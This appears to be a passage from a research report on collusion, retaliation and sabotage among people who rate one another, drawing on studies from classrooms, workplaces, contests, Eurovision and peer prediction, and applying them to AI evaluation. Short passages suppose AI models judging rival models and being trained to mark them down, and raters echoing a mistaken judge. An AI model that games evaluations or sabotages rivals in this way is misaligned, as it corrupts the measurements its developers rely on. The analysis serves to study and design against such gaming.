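Trusted judgements of AI outputs can be expensive. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on human preference data for one model, Llama 2. If an expert's judgement costs ten times as much as an ordinary rating, checking 10% of ratings doubles the total cost.

Experts may also disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

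Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers said after the discussion that they were strongly confident, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. Estimated agreement was 77% for the remaining 92 pairs, and 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

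Some of the disagreement was avoidable. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreement to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. But more careful checking would not remove the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

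Under the deterrence condition, the amount of checking needed depends heavily on how often honest raters match the trusted judgement. Suppose misreporting again saves effort worth 1, the penalty for a mismatch is 10, and a careless rater matches the trusted judgement half the time. If honest raters match it 77% of the time, the organiser has to check about 37% of ratings. If they match it 53% of the time, even checking every rating is not enough unless the penalty is raised above 33. Honest raters whose ratings were checked would then be penalised almost as often as careless ones.

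Organisers could check only the clear cases, as Baig and colleagues did when choosing their 92 pairs. But raters who can recognise clear cases could rate those carefully and guess the rest. An AI model would be cheaper than the experts, but the best one Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal only 60% of the time.

The opposite problem arises when raters or models know more than the person who checks them. Suppose a trusted judge is right 70% of the time and a rater is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The rater's honest reports match the judge's only 66% of the time. A rater who can predict the judge's opinion will do better by repeating it, including its mistakes. If the judge is too easily impressed by confident answers, the whole pool of raters will learn from the checks to prefer them.

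An organiser can check ratings without relying on opinion if later events show who was right. For research proposals, this would mean carrying some of them out. The human-written proposals that Baig and colleagues started from were for projects of about four months, so each check would take far longer than the rating itself.

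## How often people trade favourable ratings

Random draws, limits on bidding and searches for rings all have drawbacks, such as poorer matches or false accusations. Whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how often raters return favours when they can. Most of the studies of rings described so far do not measure this, because the researchers created the rings themselves. Better evidence comes from students, office workers and paid volunteers who decided for themselves whether to favour one another.

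### Students who score each other highly

First-year economics students at Aston University worked on a consultancy project in randomly chosen groups of about six. Each student then divided 100 points among the other members according to their effort. In a group of five, a student who thought everyone had worked equally hard would give the other four 25 points each. Students who received more than an equal share on average got a higher mark than their group, and those who received less got a lower one.

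Some students suspected that friends who did no work could give each other all the points. Guest and Riegler (2023), in *Assessing the impact of peer-evaluation on assessed group work*, looked for such pairs in two steps. They began by finding cases of mutual high scoring, in which two students each gave the other more than an equal share. They then removed pairs who seemed to have earned their points, by comparing each score with what the rest of the group gave the same person. If $X_{ij}$ is the number of points that student $i$ gave student $j$, and the group has $n$ members, the difference is

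$$X_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k \neq i,j} X_{kj}$$

A pair stayed on the list only if this difference was above a chosen threshold in both directions.

In their example, Jon and Robert belong to a group of five. They give each other 34 points and each of the others 22. The other three members each give Jon 25 points, 9 fewer than Robert does. They give Robert 25, 25 and 30, an average about 7 points below Jon's score for him. If the group's mark is 60 and half of each individual mark depends on the points, Jon and Robert each get about 2.7 marks more than if they had given each other 25 points.

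The 2022–23 class had 179 students in 31 groups, which made 411 pairs. In 69 pairs (16.8%), both members scored each other highly. Of these, 37 remained with a threshold of one point (9.0% of all pairs), 30 with two points (7.3%), and 17 with three points (4.1%).

The published version of the study, Riegler and Guest's *Does widespread collusion undermine the case for using peer-assessment schemes* (2025), reports potential collusion in 4–7% of pairs. But 35–55% of groups contained at least one such pair, because each group contains many pairs that might collude (15 in a group of six). Groups averaged 13 pairs, so if the suspicious pairs had been scattered at random, about 43–63% of groups would have had at least one. Collusion also harms other group members, since every extra point for a friend has to come from another member's share.

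These percentages could overestimate favour-trading. Two students who did their part of the project together may know better than the others how hard each worked. Friends may also overrate each other without meaning to, and a difference of one or two points can easily be an accident. In two earlier studies that Guest and Riegler mention, Montgomery found no reciprocity, and Magin found that it explained only 1% of the variation in students' scores for one another.

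The method misses any agreement that covers a whole group. Seven of the 31 groups divided all their points equally. Since nobody in these groups gave anyone more than an equal share, none of their pairs could count as suspicious. Their members may have worked equally hard or disliked judging one another, but they may also have agreed in advance to protect everyone's mark.

*How to Stop Collusion in Peer Review Exercises* (Ghatak, 2022) describes how students who rate each other on group projects can agree to distort their ratings. It proposes a modified formula for turning ratings into grades, which may prevent such deals. The proposal doesn't show how many students would collude without the new formula.

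In the Aston example, if the teacher ignored the scores that Jon and Robert gave each other, Jon's average would fall from 27.25 points to 25 and Robert's from 28.5 to about 26.7. This would remove any inflation from trading favourable scores, but if the two had done more than their teammates noticed, they would lose credit they deserved.

### Students who punish low marks

People can also repay a bad rating with another bad one. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, looked for this on CrowdGrader, the marking tool used by the class in which top marks had spread. Their data covered 288 assignments, 25,633 submissions and 113,169 reviews, each of which included a grade. After reviewing ended, students could rate the reviews of their own work from one star ("factually wrong; bogus") to five ("very helpful").

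De Alfaro and Shavlovsky found evidence of tit-for-tat in the stars students gave to reviews. They compared reviews whose grades were far from the consensus, which they calculated by dropping the highest and lowest grades and averaging the rest. Students who rated a review gave it one or two stars 44% of the time when its grade was more than 20% below the consensus, and 6% of the time when its grade was more than 20% above. The study did not test whether students traded grades, and trading would have been difficult because CrowdGrader assigned submissions at random.

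De Alfaro and Shavlovsky see no reason why overly harsh reviews should be less helpful than overly generous ones, so they attribute the whole difference of 38 percentage points to tit-for-tat. But some of the difference may reflect sincere ratings. A grade far below the consensus is probably a mistake, and students are more likely to notice a mistake that lowers their grade than one that raises it. Anger also seems a more likely motive than strategy, because giving one star does not raise a student's own grade.

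Retaliation could still distort the grades if reviewers expected it. By default, the stars count for 10% of a reviewer's own grade for the assignment, so a reviewer who fears a one-star rating has a reason to grade generously. CrowdGrader reduces this fear by discarding low ratings that students give in response to below-average grades. This defence is easy to apply and doesn't require knowing who is friends with whom, but it will also discard some fair complaints.

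### Colleagues who rate each other

Reciprocity might be more common when money is at stake. In *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You*, Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied a European online retailer where colleagues' ratings influence pay rises, bonuses and promotions. Employees nominate colleagues to rate them on a scale from 1 to 5, and supervisors can veto the nominations or add other raters. Employees know who rated them, but the company does not officially tell them what rating each person gave.

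Artz and colleagues analysed 35,001 ratings from two years. In 46% of cases, the employee being rated also rated the rater in the same year. These mutual ratings averaged 3.70, while one-sided ratings averaged 3.45. Adjusting for differences between the employees reduced the gap to about 0.19 to 0.21 points.

The gap could exist even if nobody traded favours, because people who work well together may nominate each other. Artz and colleagues used the supervisors' vetoes to separate the two explanations. Suppose Ann and Bob nominate each other, but a supervisor stops Bob from rating Ann. Ann still rates Bob and presumably still likes his work, but she has less to gain from flattering him.

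In the second year, ratings by people in Ann's position were 0.134 points higher than other one-sided ratings, and mutual ratings were 0.239 points higher than those same one-sided ratings. In a stricter analysis that removed all stable differences between individual employees, the figures were 0.150 and 0.211. The prospect of a rating in return therefore seems to add about 0.06 to 0.11 points, less than half of the gap between mutual ratings and other one-sided ratings.

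Supervisors did not choose their vetoes at random, so this is only a rough estimate. It may be too low, because supervisors had reason to veto the pairs most likely to overrate each other, and some employees in Ann's position may not have known about the veto. Artz and colleagues also had no independent measure of how well anyone worked.

Two other results support the idea that some employees traded favours. In the second year, mutual ratings were about 0.29 points higher than one-sided ratings if the pair had also rated each other the year before, and about 0.23 points higher if they had not. Employees may be more generous to colleagues they expect to meet again in the next round. The gap was also about 50% larger when both employees were ready for promotion but worked in different departments and at different ranks. These pairs could help each other without helping a rival, but they accounted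 for only about 4% of ratings.

The average employee received about five ratings, slightly under half of them mutual. If mutual ratings were 0.06 to 0.11 points higher on average, the employee's overall average would rise by only 0.03 to 0.05 points. The increase in mutual ratings could mean that nearly everyone was slightly generous, or that up to about one mutual rating in ten was a full point too high.

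Preventing mutual ratings could also make employees less willing to rate colleagues. Employees were 6.5 percentage points more likely to refuse at least one request to rate a colleague if a supervisor had vetoed one of their own mutual nominations. Vetoes of one-sided nominations had no clear effect. Supervisors also seemed to value mutual ratings, since they were about seven percentage points less likely to veto mutual nominations. A ban at this company could easily lose more information than it saved.

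### Returning favours in a dice experiment

Neither the retailer nor the university knew what completely honest ratings would have looked like. Li, Louis and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* by using die rolls. They asked participants in Britain and the United States, recruited through the website Prolific, to each roll a die and report the result. A report of one to five paid another participant a bonus of that many pounds, and a six paid nothing.

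Honest reports would average £2.50. Nobody could check an individual roll, but a higher average would suggest that some people had lied to help others. Participants could increase their own bonus by lying only by encouraging the other person to be generous in return.

Li and colleagues tried four arrangements. In a large anonymous group, people reported for someone who was not reporting for them. In simultaneous pairs, two people reported for each other without seeing the other's report. In sequential pairs, the second person saw the first person's report before reporting. In chains of three, the first person reported for the second, who saw that report and then reported for the third.

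| Who made the report | Number of reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the anonymous group | 165 | £2.66 |
| Both members of simultaneous pairs | 163 | £2.88 |
| First person in sequential pairs | 151 | £3.05 |
| Second person in sequential pairs | 151 | £2.79 |
| First person in chains | 155 | £3.05 |
| Second person in chains | 155 | £2.83 |

In every row except the first, reports were significantly higher than honest ones would have been. Most of the differences between rows were not significant. The first people in sequential pairs reported more than people in simultaneous pairs, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33). The difference between simultaneous pairs and the anonymous group was not significant either (p = 0.29). The strongest contrast, between the first people in sequential pairs and the anonymous group,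 narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05 (p = 0.054).

The experiment may have been too small to detect reciprocity of the expected size. In Li and colleagues' model, people dislike lying and prefer to be generous to generous people. Suppose the first person rolls a number worth $s$ pounds, reports $x$ and later receives $y$. Their satisfaction is

$$y - (x - s)^2 + (a_1 + a_2)\,x$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how generous the two people are. The second person sees only $x$, and cannot tell whether a high report came from generosity or a lucky roll. If generosity and rolls vary equally, the model predicts that the second person will give 20p more for each extra pound they receive. The first person, expecting this, will add 10p to their report. With about 150 people in each group, a difference of 10p in the averages would be lost among differences due to chance.

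The second person's response to the first was easier to detect. For each extra pound they received, the second person's report rose by about 16p more in sequential pairs than in chains. In chains, people who received a high report were no more generous to the third person. The evidence for sequential pairs is modest, because the simple correlation between the two reports was 0.14 and was significant only at the 10% level.

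If the 16p estimate is right, someone who rolled a one and reported a five could expect to get back about 64p. But the first people reported numbers just as high in chains, where nobody could repay them, and about the same share reported a five (31% in pairs and 28% in chains, compared with the 17% expected if everyone were honest). Li and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether people inflated their reports in the hope of a return.

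The participants played once, usually for less than five minutes. People who rate one another every week would have more time to learn that rating others generously benefits them. They would also have more to lose if they were caught, a risk that nobody in the experiment faced.

A German television game show offers evidence from people with more at stake. Franke and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Strategic Reciprocity in a Contest with Large Stakes*, studied contestants who performed in turn and rated one another. Later contestants had to rate earlier ones before being rated by them, so they had a reason to be generous. The study found that earlier contestants benefited substantially. Li and colleagues caution that ratings may also have changed because contestants were learning as the show went on.

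Rivals also have a reason to mark each other down, but they don't always act on it. Schüller, Tauchmann and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in the TV show "Come Dine With Me"*, describe another German programme, in which five contestants cook for one another and their scores stay secret until the broadcast. In 212 rounds, the contestants never all gave one another the lowest score, according to *When Focal Points are Out of Focus*.

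### What carries over to annotators who never meet

Li and colleagues' anonymous group is the closest comparison for annotators who review one another's labels as strangers. Its members could help a stranger at the researchers' expense, much as an annotator can approve a stranger's careless label at the employer's expense. Their average of £2.66 was not significantly higher than honest reports would have produced. Annotators might be even more cautious, since they could lose their jobs.

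The results from Aston and the retailer apply better to annotators who share an office or a group chat, or who review the same few colleagues every week. In both places, people knew whom they were rating and could expect to be rated by them. Retaliation requires less familiarity, because an annotator can resent a rejection without knowing who it came from. A firm that lets annotators rate their reviewers should therefore expect some low ratings to be revenge. Hiding names does not remove all favouritism. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky cite a study of online courses in which students gave higher grades to people from their own country even though the grading was anonymous.

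Random assignment may be enough to make favour-trading rare in a large pool. Suppose each of 1,000 annotators submits a batch of labels and three others, drawn at random, review it. If Ann reviews Bob's batch, the chance that Bob also reviews hers is 3 in 999. Even if 7% of pairs traded favours whenever they reviewed each other, as in the higher Aston estimate, only about one review in 4,800 would be part of a trade. In a pool of 12, it would be about one in 50. A firm with a large pool would gain little from more complicated assignment rules unless rings could influence who reviewed whom. With a small pool, it might do better to forbid mutual reviews if it has enough qualified reviewers.

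If two companies traded votes on Arena, their voters would be more like the television contestants, because the stakes are high. But neither company could easily check whether the other had kept its promise, since the site does not show who cast each vote.

To find out how common favour-trading is among annotators, researchers would need records of who reviewed whom, whether reviewers could see names, and whether each label was correct. An annotation firm could collect these by planting labels with known errors. It would randomly assign some reviewers to colleagues who also reviewed them and others to colleagues who did not, and it could also randomly vary whether reviewers saw names. If reviewers approved more errors in mutual reviews, especially when they could see names, they would probably be returning favours.

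The test would have to be large. If reviewers miss 10% of errors in one-sided reviews and 12% in mutual ones, the firm would need about 3,800 planted errors in each type of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each reviewer saw many of the errors.

This would reveal the average effect, but to learn how many pairs were responsible, the firm would have to test the same pairs repeatedly. An honest reviewer who misses 10% of errors has less than one chance in 100,000 of missing ten or more out of 20. If two reviewers each missed that many in the other's labels, they would be either trading favours or not reading. The firm could tell which by checking whether they caught the same kinds of errors in strangers' work.

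## How raters behave when they compete with those they rate

The students and employees who traded favours could usually help a colleague without losing much themselves. Contestants instead have a reason to mark their rivals down, but most mark them down far less than they could.

### Strong designers mark down strong rivals

Threadless sells T-shirts printed with designs that users submit to weekly contests. Users rate the designs from zero to five stars, and the company chooses three to six winners from those with the highest average ratings. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) studied 38 million ratings from 511 contests held between 2001 and 2011. The ratings came from about 75,000 people, all of whom had entered designs at some point.

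A zero-star rating may sincerely reflect a bad design. To identify strategic ones, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's ratings in weeks when they had a design in the contest with their ratings in weeks when they did not, which accounts for raters who are always harsh. They also compared competitors' and outsiders' ratings of the same design, which accounts for designs that deserve a low score. They treated any remaining increase in zero-star ratings as sabotage.

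On average, there was no sign that people marked down their competitors. They were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a design zero stars when they were competing against it. Three quarters of people rated their own designs, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's designs was 1.8.

The average conceals a difference between strong and weak designers. Riedl and colleagues measured skill by the average rating of a designer's earlier entries. If the rater's skill is $s$ and the rival's is $t$, their estimates imply that competing changes the probability of a zero-star rating by

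$$-0.071 + 0.012\,s + 0.019\,t$$

Two designers of about average skill (2.3) are as likely to give each other zero stars when they compete as when they don't. If both have a skill of 1.5, each is about 2.5 percentage points less likely to give the other zero stars when they compete. If both have a skill of 3.5, each is almost 4 points more likely to do so.

Strong designers may target each other because they gain the most by doing so. In Riedl and colleagues' model, a designer's chance of winning is their own total score divided by everyone's total. They give the example of a $5,000 prize, 10 strong designers whose work deserves 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, 30 weak designers whose work deserves 0.2, and 100 outsiders. If all 140 people rate every design honestly, each strong designer scores 112, each weak one scores 28, and the scores add up to 1,960. A strong designer who gives a strong rival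 zero instead of 0.8 raises their own chance from 112/1,960 to 112/1,959.2, which is worth about 12 cents. The gain is only about 3 cents when a weak designer gives zero to a strong rival, or when a strong designer gives zero to a weak one.

These gains are so small that even a slight dislike of lying could outweigh them. They also shrink as the crowd grows. With 1,000 outsiders instead of 100, the 12 cents would fall to less than 2. Threadless contests had about 400 entries on average, yet strong designers still marked one another down, perhaps because it took only a click. The estimates combine contests of 2 to 848 entries, so they don't show whether sabotage becomes rarer as contests grow.

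People who had rated many designs were less likely to sabotage rivals, while those who had entered many designs were more likely to. Past winners were more likely both to sabotage others and to be sabotaged. How long someone had belonged to the community made no difference. Riedl and colleagues suggest that designers who are kind to weak rivals feel freer to mark down strong ones. A simpler explanation is that designers like to encourage beginners and lie only when it might help them win.

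### Bigger prizes and closer contests

Strong designers might sincerely become more critical when they have just worked on a design of their own. To test this, Riedl and colleagues used a change in July 2005, when Threadless doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Before the change, competing made people, on average, 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a zero-star rating. In the six months after it, competing made them only 1.5 points less likely to. This 2.2-point shift suggests that money affected the ratings.

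Some of this change may instead be due to a rule Threadless had introduced less than eleven weeks earlier, which eliminated designs that averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings and so made an early zero more damaging. However, competitors did not become harsher in the four weeks before the prize increase.

The timing of designers' ratings also suggests that they gave themselves five stars out of strategy rather than vanity. A designer's own rating typically came 43% of the way through the sequence of ratings for their design before the elimination rule, and 25% of the way through afterwards. Designers who merely overestimated their work would have had no reason to start rating it earlier after the rule was introduced.

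Riedl and colleagues recalculated the rankings without competitors' ratings to find out whether strategic ratings had changed the results. The top design changed in 12% of contests, and at least one of the top three places changed in 48%. In close contests, the figures were 25% and 65%. These figures probably overstate the effect of strategic ratings, because excluding all competitors' ratings also removes honest ones. Competitors gave about a fifth of all ratings, and removing a random fifth would change some close results too.

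Sabotage also affected which designers came back. Designers in the weakest fifth who suffered one standard deviation more sabotage were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest, while those in the strongest fifth were 12% more likely. Riedl and colleagues conclude that a site may benefit from allowing some strategic rating. That may be true for a company that wants a steady supply of T-shirts, but a leaderboard's main purpose is to measure quality, and tolerating sabotage would make it less accurate.

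### Experiments with rivals

Researchers can set the level of competition in a laboratory, whereas Threadless did not choose at random who competed with whom. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had participants draw pictures on a computer and submit each one to an exhibition of their choice. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, the 144 participants each scored three of the others' pictures from 0 to 10 in every round, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their creators money.

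Every displayed picture earned a fixed sum in the non-competitive version, but in the competitive version the successful creators split the reward, so each additional success reduced the others' shares. Many reviewers then deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Anonymity could not prevent this, because reviewers only needed to know which exhibition a picture was for. Reviewers also agreed with one another less.

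RealKM's *Brain power* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that competition increased the rejection rate by 20%. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the experiment and found that the displayed pictures were no better on average, because reviewers had also rejected more good ones. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have simply raised their standards, which should have improved the displayed pictures. Competition did make the pictures more varied and innovative, so an organiser might still want contestants to compete, but leave the scoring to people with nothing to win.

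Another experiment shows how people behave when they can score themselves as well as their rivals. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) put 140 people in groups of five and asked them to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Everyone then scored all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50), and the others got 50 kronor each.

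The best strategy for winning was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight people (5.7%) did so. On average, people gave themselves 7.1 and their rivals 4.3. Some of that gap may reflect sincere opinion, since people may find their own jokes and ideas more original than others do.

The scores were biased but still contained useful information. If everyone had followed the selfish strategy, all five would have tied, each with a 20% chance of winning. Instead, the person whose list ranked highest on an independent measure of creativity won 38% of the time, and the person ranked lowest never won.

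Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they don't want others to think they cheated. In their model, winning is worth

$$1 - \theta c$$

where $c$ is how much the others believe the winner cheated and $\theta$ is how much the winner minds. To test this, they told half the participants that everyone would see the independent ranking at the end, which would make an undeserved win more obvious. Two of these participants used the selfish strategy, compared with six of the others. The best person won slightly more often in these groups, but the experiment was too small to show whether the ranking was responsible.

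### Letting a crowd or experts choose the winner

An organiser can avoid votes from rivals by asking experts to choose the winner, but this may discourage people from entering. Chen, Xu and Liu (2020), in *Effect of Crowd Voting on Participation in Crowdsourcing Contests*, studied 102 contests on Zooppa, a website where people make advertisements for companies. Sponsors there can have experts award some prizes and users vote on others. In one contest for Italian shoes, experts awarded $1,720 and the crowd awarded $2,100, or 55% of the money.

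The odds that a user would enter a contest rose by about 7% for every ten percentage points of prize money awarded by the crowd instead of experts. If that held over the whole range, the odds of entry would be almost twice as high for a contest judged entirely by the crowd as for one judged entirely by experts. Crowd voting appealed less to users with high expertise and more to those with high status in the community. Chen, Xu and Liu had predicted this, reasoning that experts' judgements should favour skill, while popular users can expect votes from their friends.

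The study suggests that a crowd vote would bring in more entries but not necessarily the best contestants. It measures who enters, so it doesn't show whether crowds or experts pick better winners. An organiser who wants to keep the crowd involved could compromise by hiding how votes count, as in the 99designs experiments.

### How photo.net's users adapted to new rules

Users of the photography website photo.net rated one another's pictures, and pictures with high scores appeared on a page of top-rated photos. The site tried to stop strategic ratings while still letting users vote. *Revenge rating and tweak critique at photo.net* (Reagle, 2015) reviews about 500 forum discussions, mostly from 2000 to 2005, to see how users responded as the rules changed.

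| Start of rule | Rule | How some users responded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Ratings were anonymous | They used false accounts to raise their own and their friends' scores and lower their enemies' |
| August 2001 | Everyone could see who gave each rating | They exchanged high ratings |
| By 2002 | Ratings below five required a comment | They gave high ratings, which needed no explanation |
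| 2004 | Photographers saw their average and who had rated them, but not who gave which rating | They collected a few top ratings, then withdrew the photo from further rating |

Publishing the ratings reduced revenge but did not end it. One user who gave a photo two low marks received the same marks from its photographer within 20 minutes. Friendly ratings also drove the average score from a little over 5 to more than 7 out of 10 in about a year. Older photos disappeared from the top pages because they had been rated before the inflation.

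Under the 2004 rule, a compromise, friends could no longer prove that they had kept a bargain, and angry photographers could not be sure whom to blame. The site's administrator said in 2005 that the rule was much better at bringing out the best photos. But he was judging his own reform, and we cannot tell from forum discussions how many users cheated under each rule. The European retailer whose employees rated one another had a similar arrangement, and some employees still seemed to trade favours.

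Photo.net's experience suggests that an organiser should expect a new rule to change the kind of manipulation as well as the amount.

### Vote trading or shared taste at Eurovision

In the Eurovision Song Contest, countries award points to one another's songs, and some pairs regularly favour each other. VoxEU, a website of economic commentary, reports that Cyprus gives Greece an average of 7.41 points more than Greece receives from countries in general, and Greece gives Cyprus 6.26 points more than Cyprus's average. These scores could reflect a pact, or they could reflect shared taste, since Greek and Cypriot audiences have a language and much of their popular culture in common.

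Ginsburgh and Noury (2008), in *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, tested for vote trading while controlling for song quality and the linguistic and cultural closeness of the countries. They concluded that quality and closeness explained what looked like vote trading. Clerides and Stengos, in *Love Thy Neighbour, Love Thy Kin*, analysed the contests from 1981 to 2005 but found groups of countries that systematically exchanged points regardless of quality, and some evidence of reciprocity.

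The two studies agree that culture matters. They differ on whether countries also respond to the points they receive. An analyst could investigate this by looking at changes from year to year. Let $x_{ij,t}$ be the points that country $i$ gives country $j$ in year $t$. A simple model is

$$x_{ij,t} = a_{ij} + q_{j,t} + r\,x_{ji,t-1}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is country $i$'s lasting taste for country $j$'s music, $q_{j,t}$ is the quality of its song in year $t$, and $r$ is how strongly country $i$ responds to the points it received from $j$ the year before. If countries vote only according to taste and quality, $r$ is zero. If $r$ were 0.5 and Greece gave Cyprus four fewer points than usual one year, Cyprus would give Greece two fewer the next year.

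This test could miss a pact that both sides always kept, because the pact would have the same effect every year and look like lasting taste. Changes in who can repay a vote would be better evidence. If Greece could vote but had no song in the contest, Cyprus could not return a favour that year. Under a pact, Greece should then be less generous to Cyprus, though Greek viewers' taste in music would not have changed. The organisers could also ask people in both countries to score recordings without knowing which country had entered them. If the favouritism remained, shared taste would be the more likely cause, although the language of a song might reveal its origin.

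### Which raters of AI are competitors

Arena voters who work for model developers are the closest equivalent to Threadless's designers. When their own model appears, a single vote can raise its rating and lower a rival's. When two rivals appear, they can vote against the one closer to their own model in the ranking. The Threadless results suggest that employees of the leading developers would be most tempted to do this, and that they would mostly target other leaders. An employee of a small developer would gain little by voting against a model 200 points ahead.

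Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names, but it also removes the restraint that Dufwenberg and colleagues describe, because others cannot see who voted dishonestly. An individual employee may not bother, since the whole company shares any benefit from a higher ranking. A manager who organised colleagues to vote would have more reason to make the effort.

Employees might also sincerely prefer their own model's style because they helped create it. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) deals with a similar problem in workplace ratings. It compares how much extra credit peers and other raters give a colleague for meeting the requirements for promotion. If peers give less, they may be holding back a rival.

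Arena could do something similar when a developer releases a better model, if it knew where some of its voters worked. Suppose the new version wins 60% of its comparisons among ordinary voters, up from 50% for the old one, but only 42% among a competitor's employees, up from 40%. The employees might have favoured the old version less because of taste. The much smaller rise among them would be more suspicious, though they might also care less about whatever had improved. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) provides a statistical test for strategic behaviour that limits false alarms, for use when raters rank their rivals instead of choosing between pairs.

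An AI model that judges other models competes with them in this sense only if its instructions or training make its success depend on their failure. If a developer trained several models to rank highly in a contest that they also judged, training could reward them for marking one another down. Developers can avoid this by using an impartial rule, such as the partition rule, or by having an outside judge score the models' answers.

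## Whether paid raters settle on honesty, and how large a ring must be

If contractors who rate AI answers collude, they will probably do it for the pay. Peer prediction makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but raters may settle on another, such as always giving the same report, if it pays more. Miller and colleagues expected raters to choose honesty anyway, because they cannot easily communicate and many would rather not lie.

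### A game about Halloween sweets

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this expectation on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween, which was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave M&M's to 20% of children and the other to 70%, and the rest got gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. A player with M&M's had reason to think the others had them too, just as a rater who likes an answer expects other raters to like it.

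The clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the claims of the others in the group. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. Players were told that false claims were acceptable and that the clown could not check them.

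Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules. Two compared each player with one other player and paid mainly for matching claims. The other two compared each player with all three others and paid the most when exactly two of the three agreed with the player. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Players honest throughout | Games that ended in honesty |
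|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with M&M's paying more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 15% | 5% |
| Matching, with both sweets paying the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | – | under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 20% | none |
| Unanimity is an equilibrium but pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | 16% | none |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | – | 67% | – |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's, whichever sweet they had, rose from 8% to about 46%. Under the second, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Players explained afterwards that they had noticed this and coordinated on purpose, though they had not talked to each other.

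The last two group rules prevented most players from reaching unanimity but did not make them honest. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half the players chose their claims almost at random. When unanimity paid badly, players still earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned if all had been honest. Groups could earn more than they would by being honest if, for example, three players claimed M&M's and the fourth claimed gummy bears, which paid the three $1.50 each and the fourth $0.10.

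Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than scheming. But the people on flat pay also had no partners to coordinate with or copy, so the payment rule alone may not explain the difference in honesty. The group games made coordination unusually easy, because players kept the same partners and saw their claims. Gao and colleagues suggest giving players new partners each round.

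The flat-pay result is also hard to apply to annotation, because a player only had to name the sweet on the screen, while an annotator may have to read two long answers. An annotator on flat pay can save that effort by guessing, so a developer would still need spot checks.

Other evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues describe an anonymous 2012 survey by John and colleagues, in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when Prelec's Bayesian truth serum determined the reward. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which introduced Correlated Agreement, cites a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Lehmann reviewed an attempt to test peer prediction on long-term forecasts, but the participants did worse than random guessing under every payment scheme.

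### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that Gao and colleagues told players the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A real organiser would have good reason to tell them. But doing so would probably not have helped under the two matching rules, because players could see from the payment table that unanimity paid more.

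Kong and colleagues therefore changed the payments so that honesty would earn more than any other equilibrium. Their method covers items with two possible reports, such as "good" and "bad", and requires the organiser to know what pattern of judgements to expect. They prove that Miller and colleagues' rule has seven to nine equilibria in this case, including honesty, always saying "good" and always saying "bad". In most of the others, raters choose some of their reports at random.

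The organiser first chooses payments under which honest reporting pays more than every other equilibrium except the two in which everyone always gives the same report. In one version, two raters who disagree get nothing, two who both give the rarer report get 1, and two who both give the more common report get somewhat less than 1.

The organiser then fines a rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. A rater's own report cannot affect whether they are fined, so the fine does not change which report pays best. But if everyone always reports "good", everyone pays the fine every time.

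Honest raters are sometimes unanimous too, so the method needs enough raters to make this rare. In an example from Kong and colleagues, the share of raters who would call an item good is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If a rater is compared with only three other honest raters, those three will all agree with one another about 41% of the time. With 29 others, this falls to about 0.4%. Kong and colleagues calculate that this example needs at most 30 raters, but that is still far more than most developers could afford for each answer.

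A ring that included everyone could also avoid the fine by having two members dissent on each item. No rater would then see unanimous colleagues, and the other 28 would still earn almost the maximum. This is not an equilibrium, because each dissenter would gain by matching the majority's report. The ring's members would need to trust one another to take turns dissenting.

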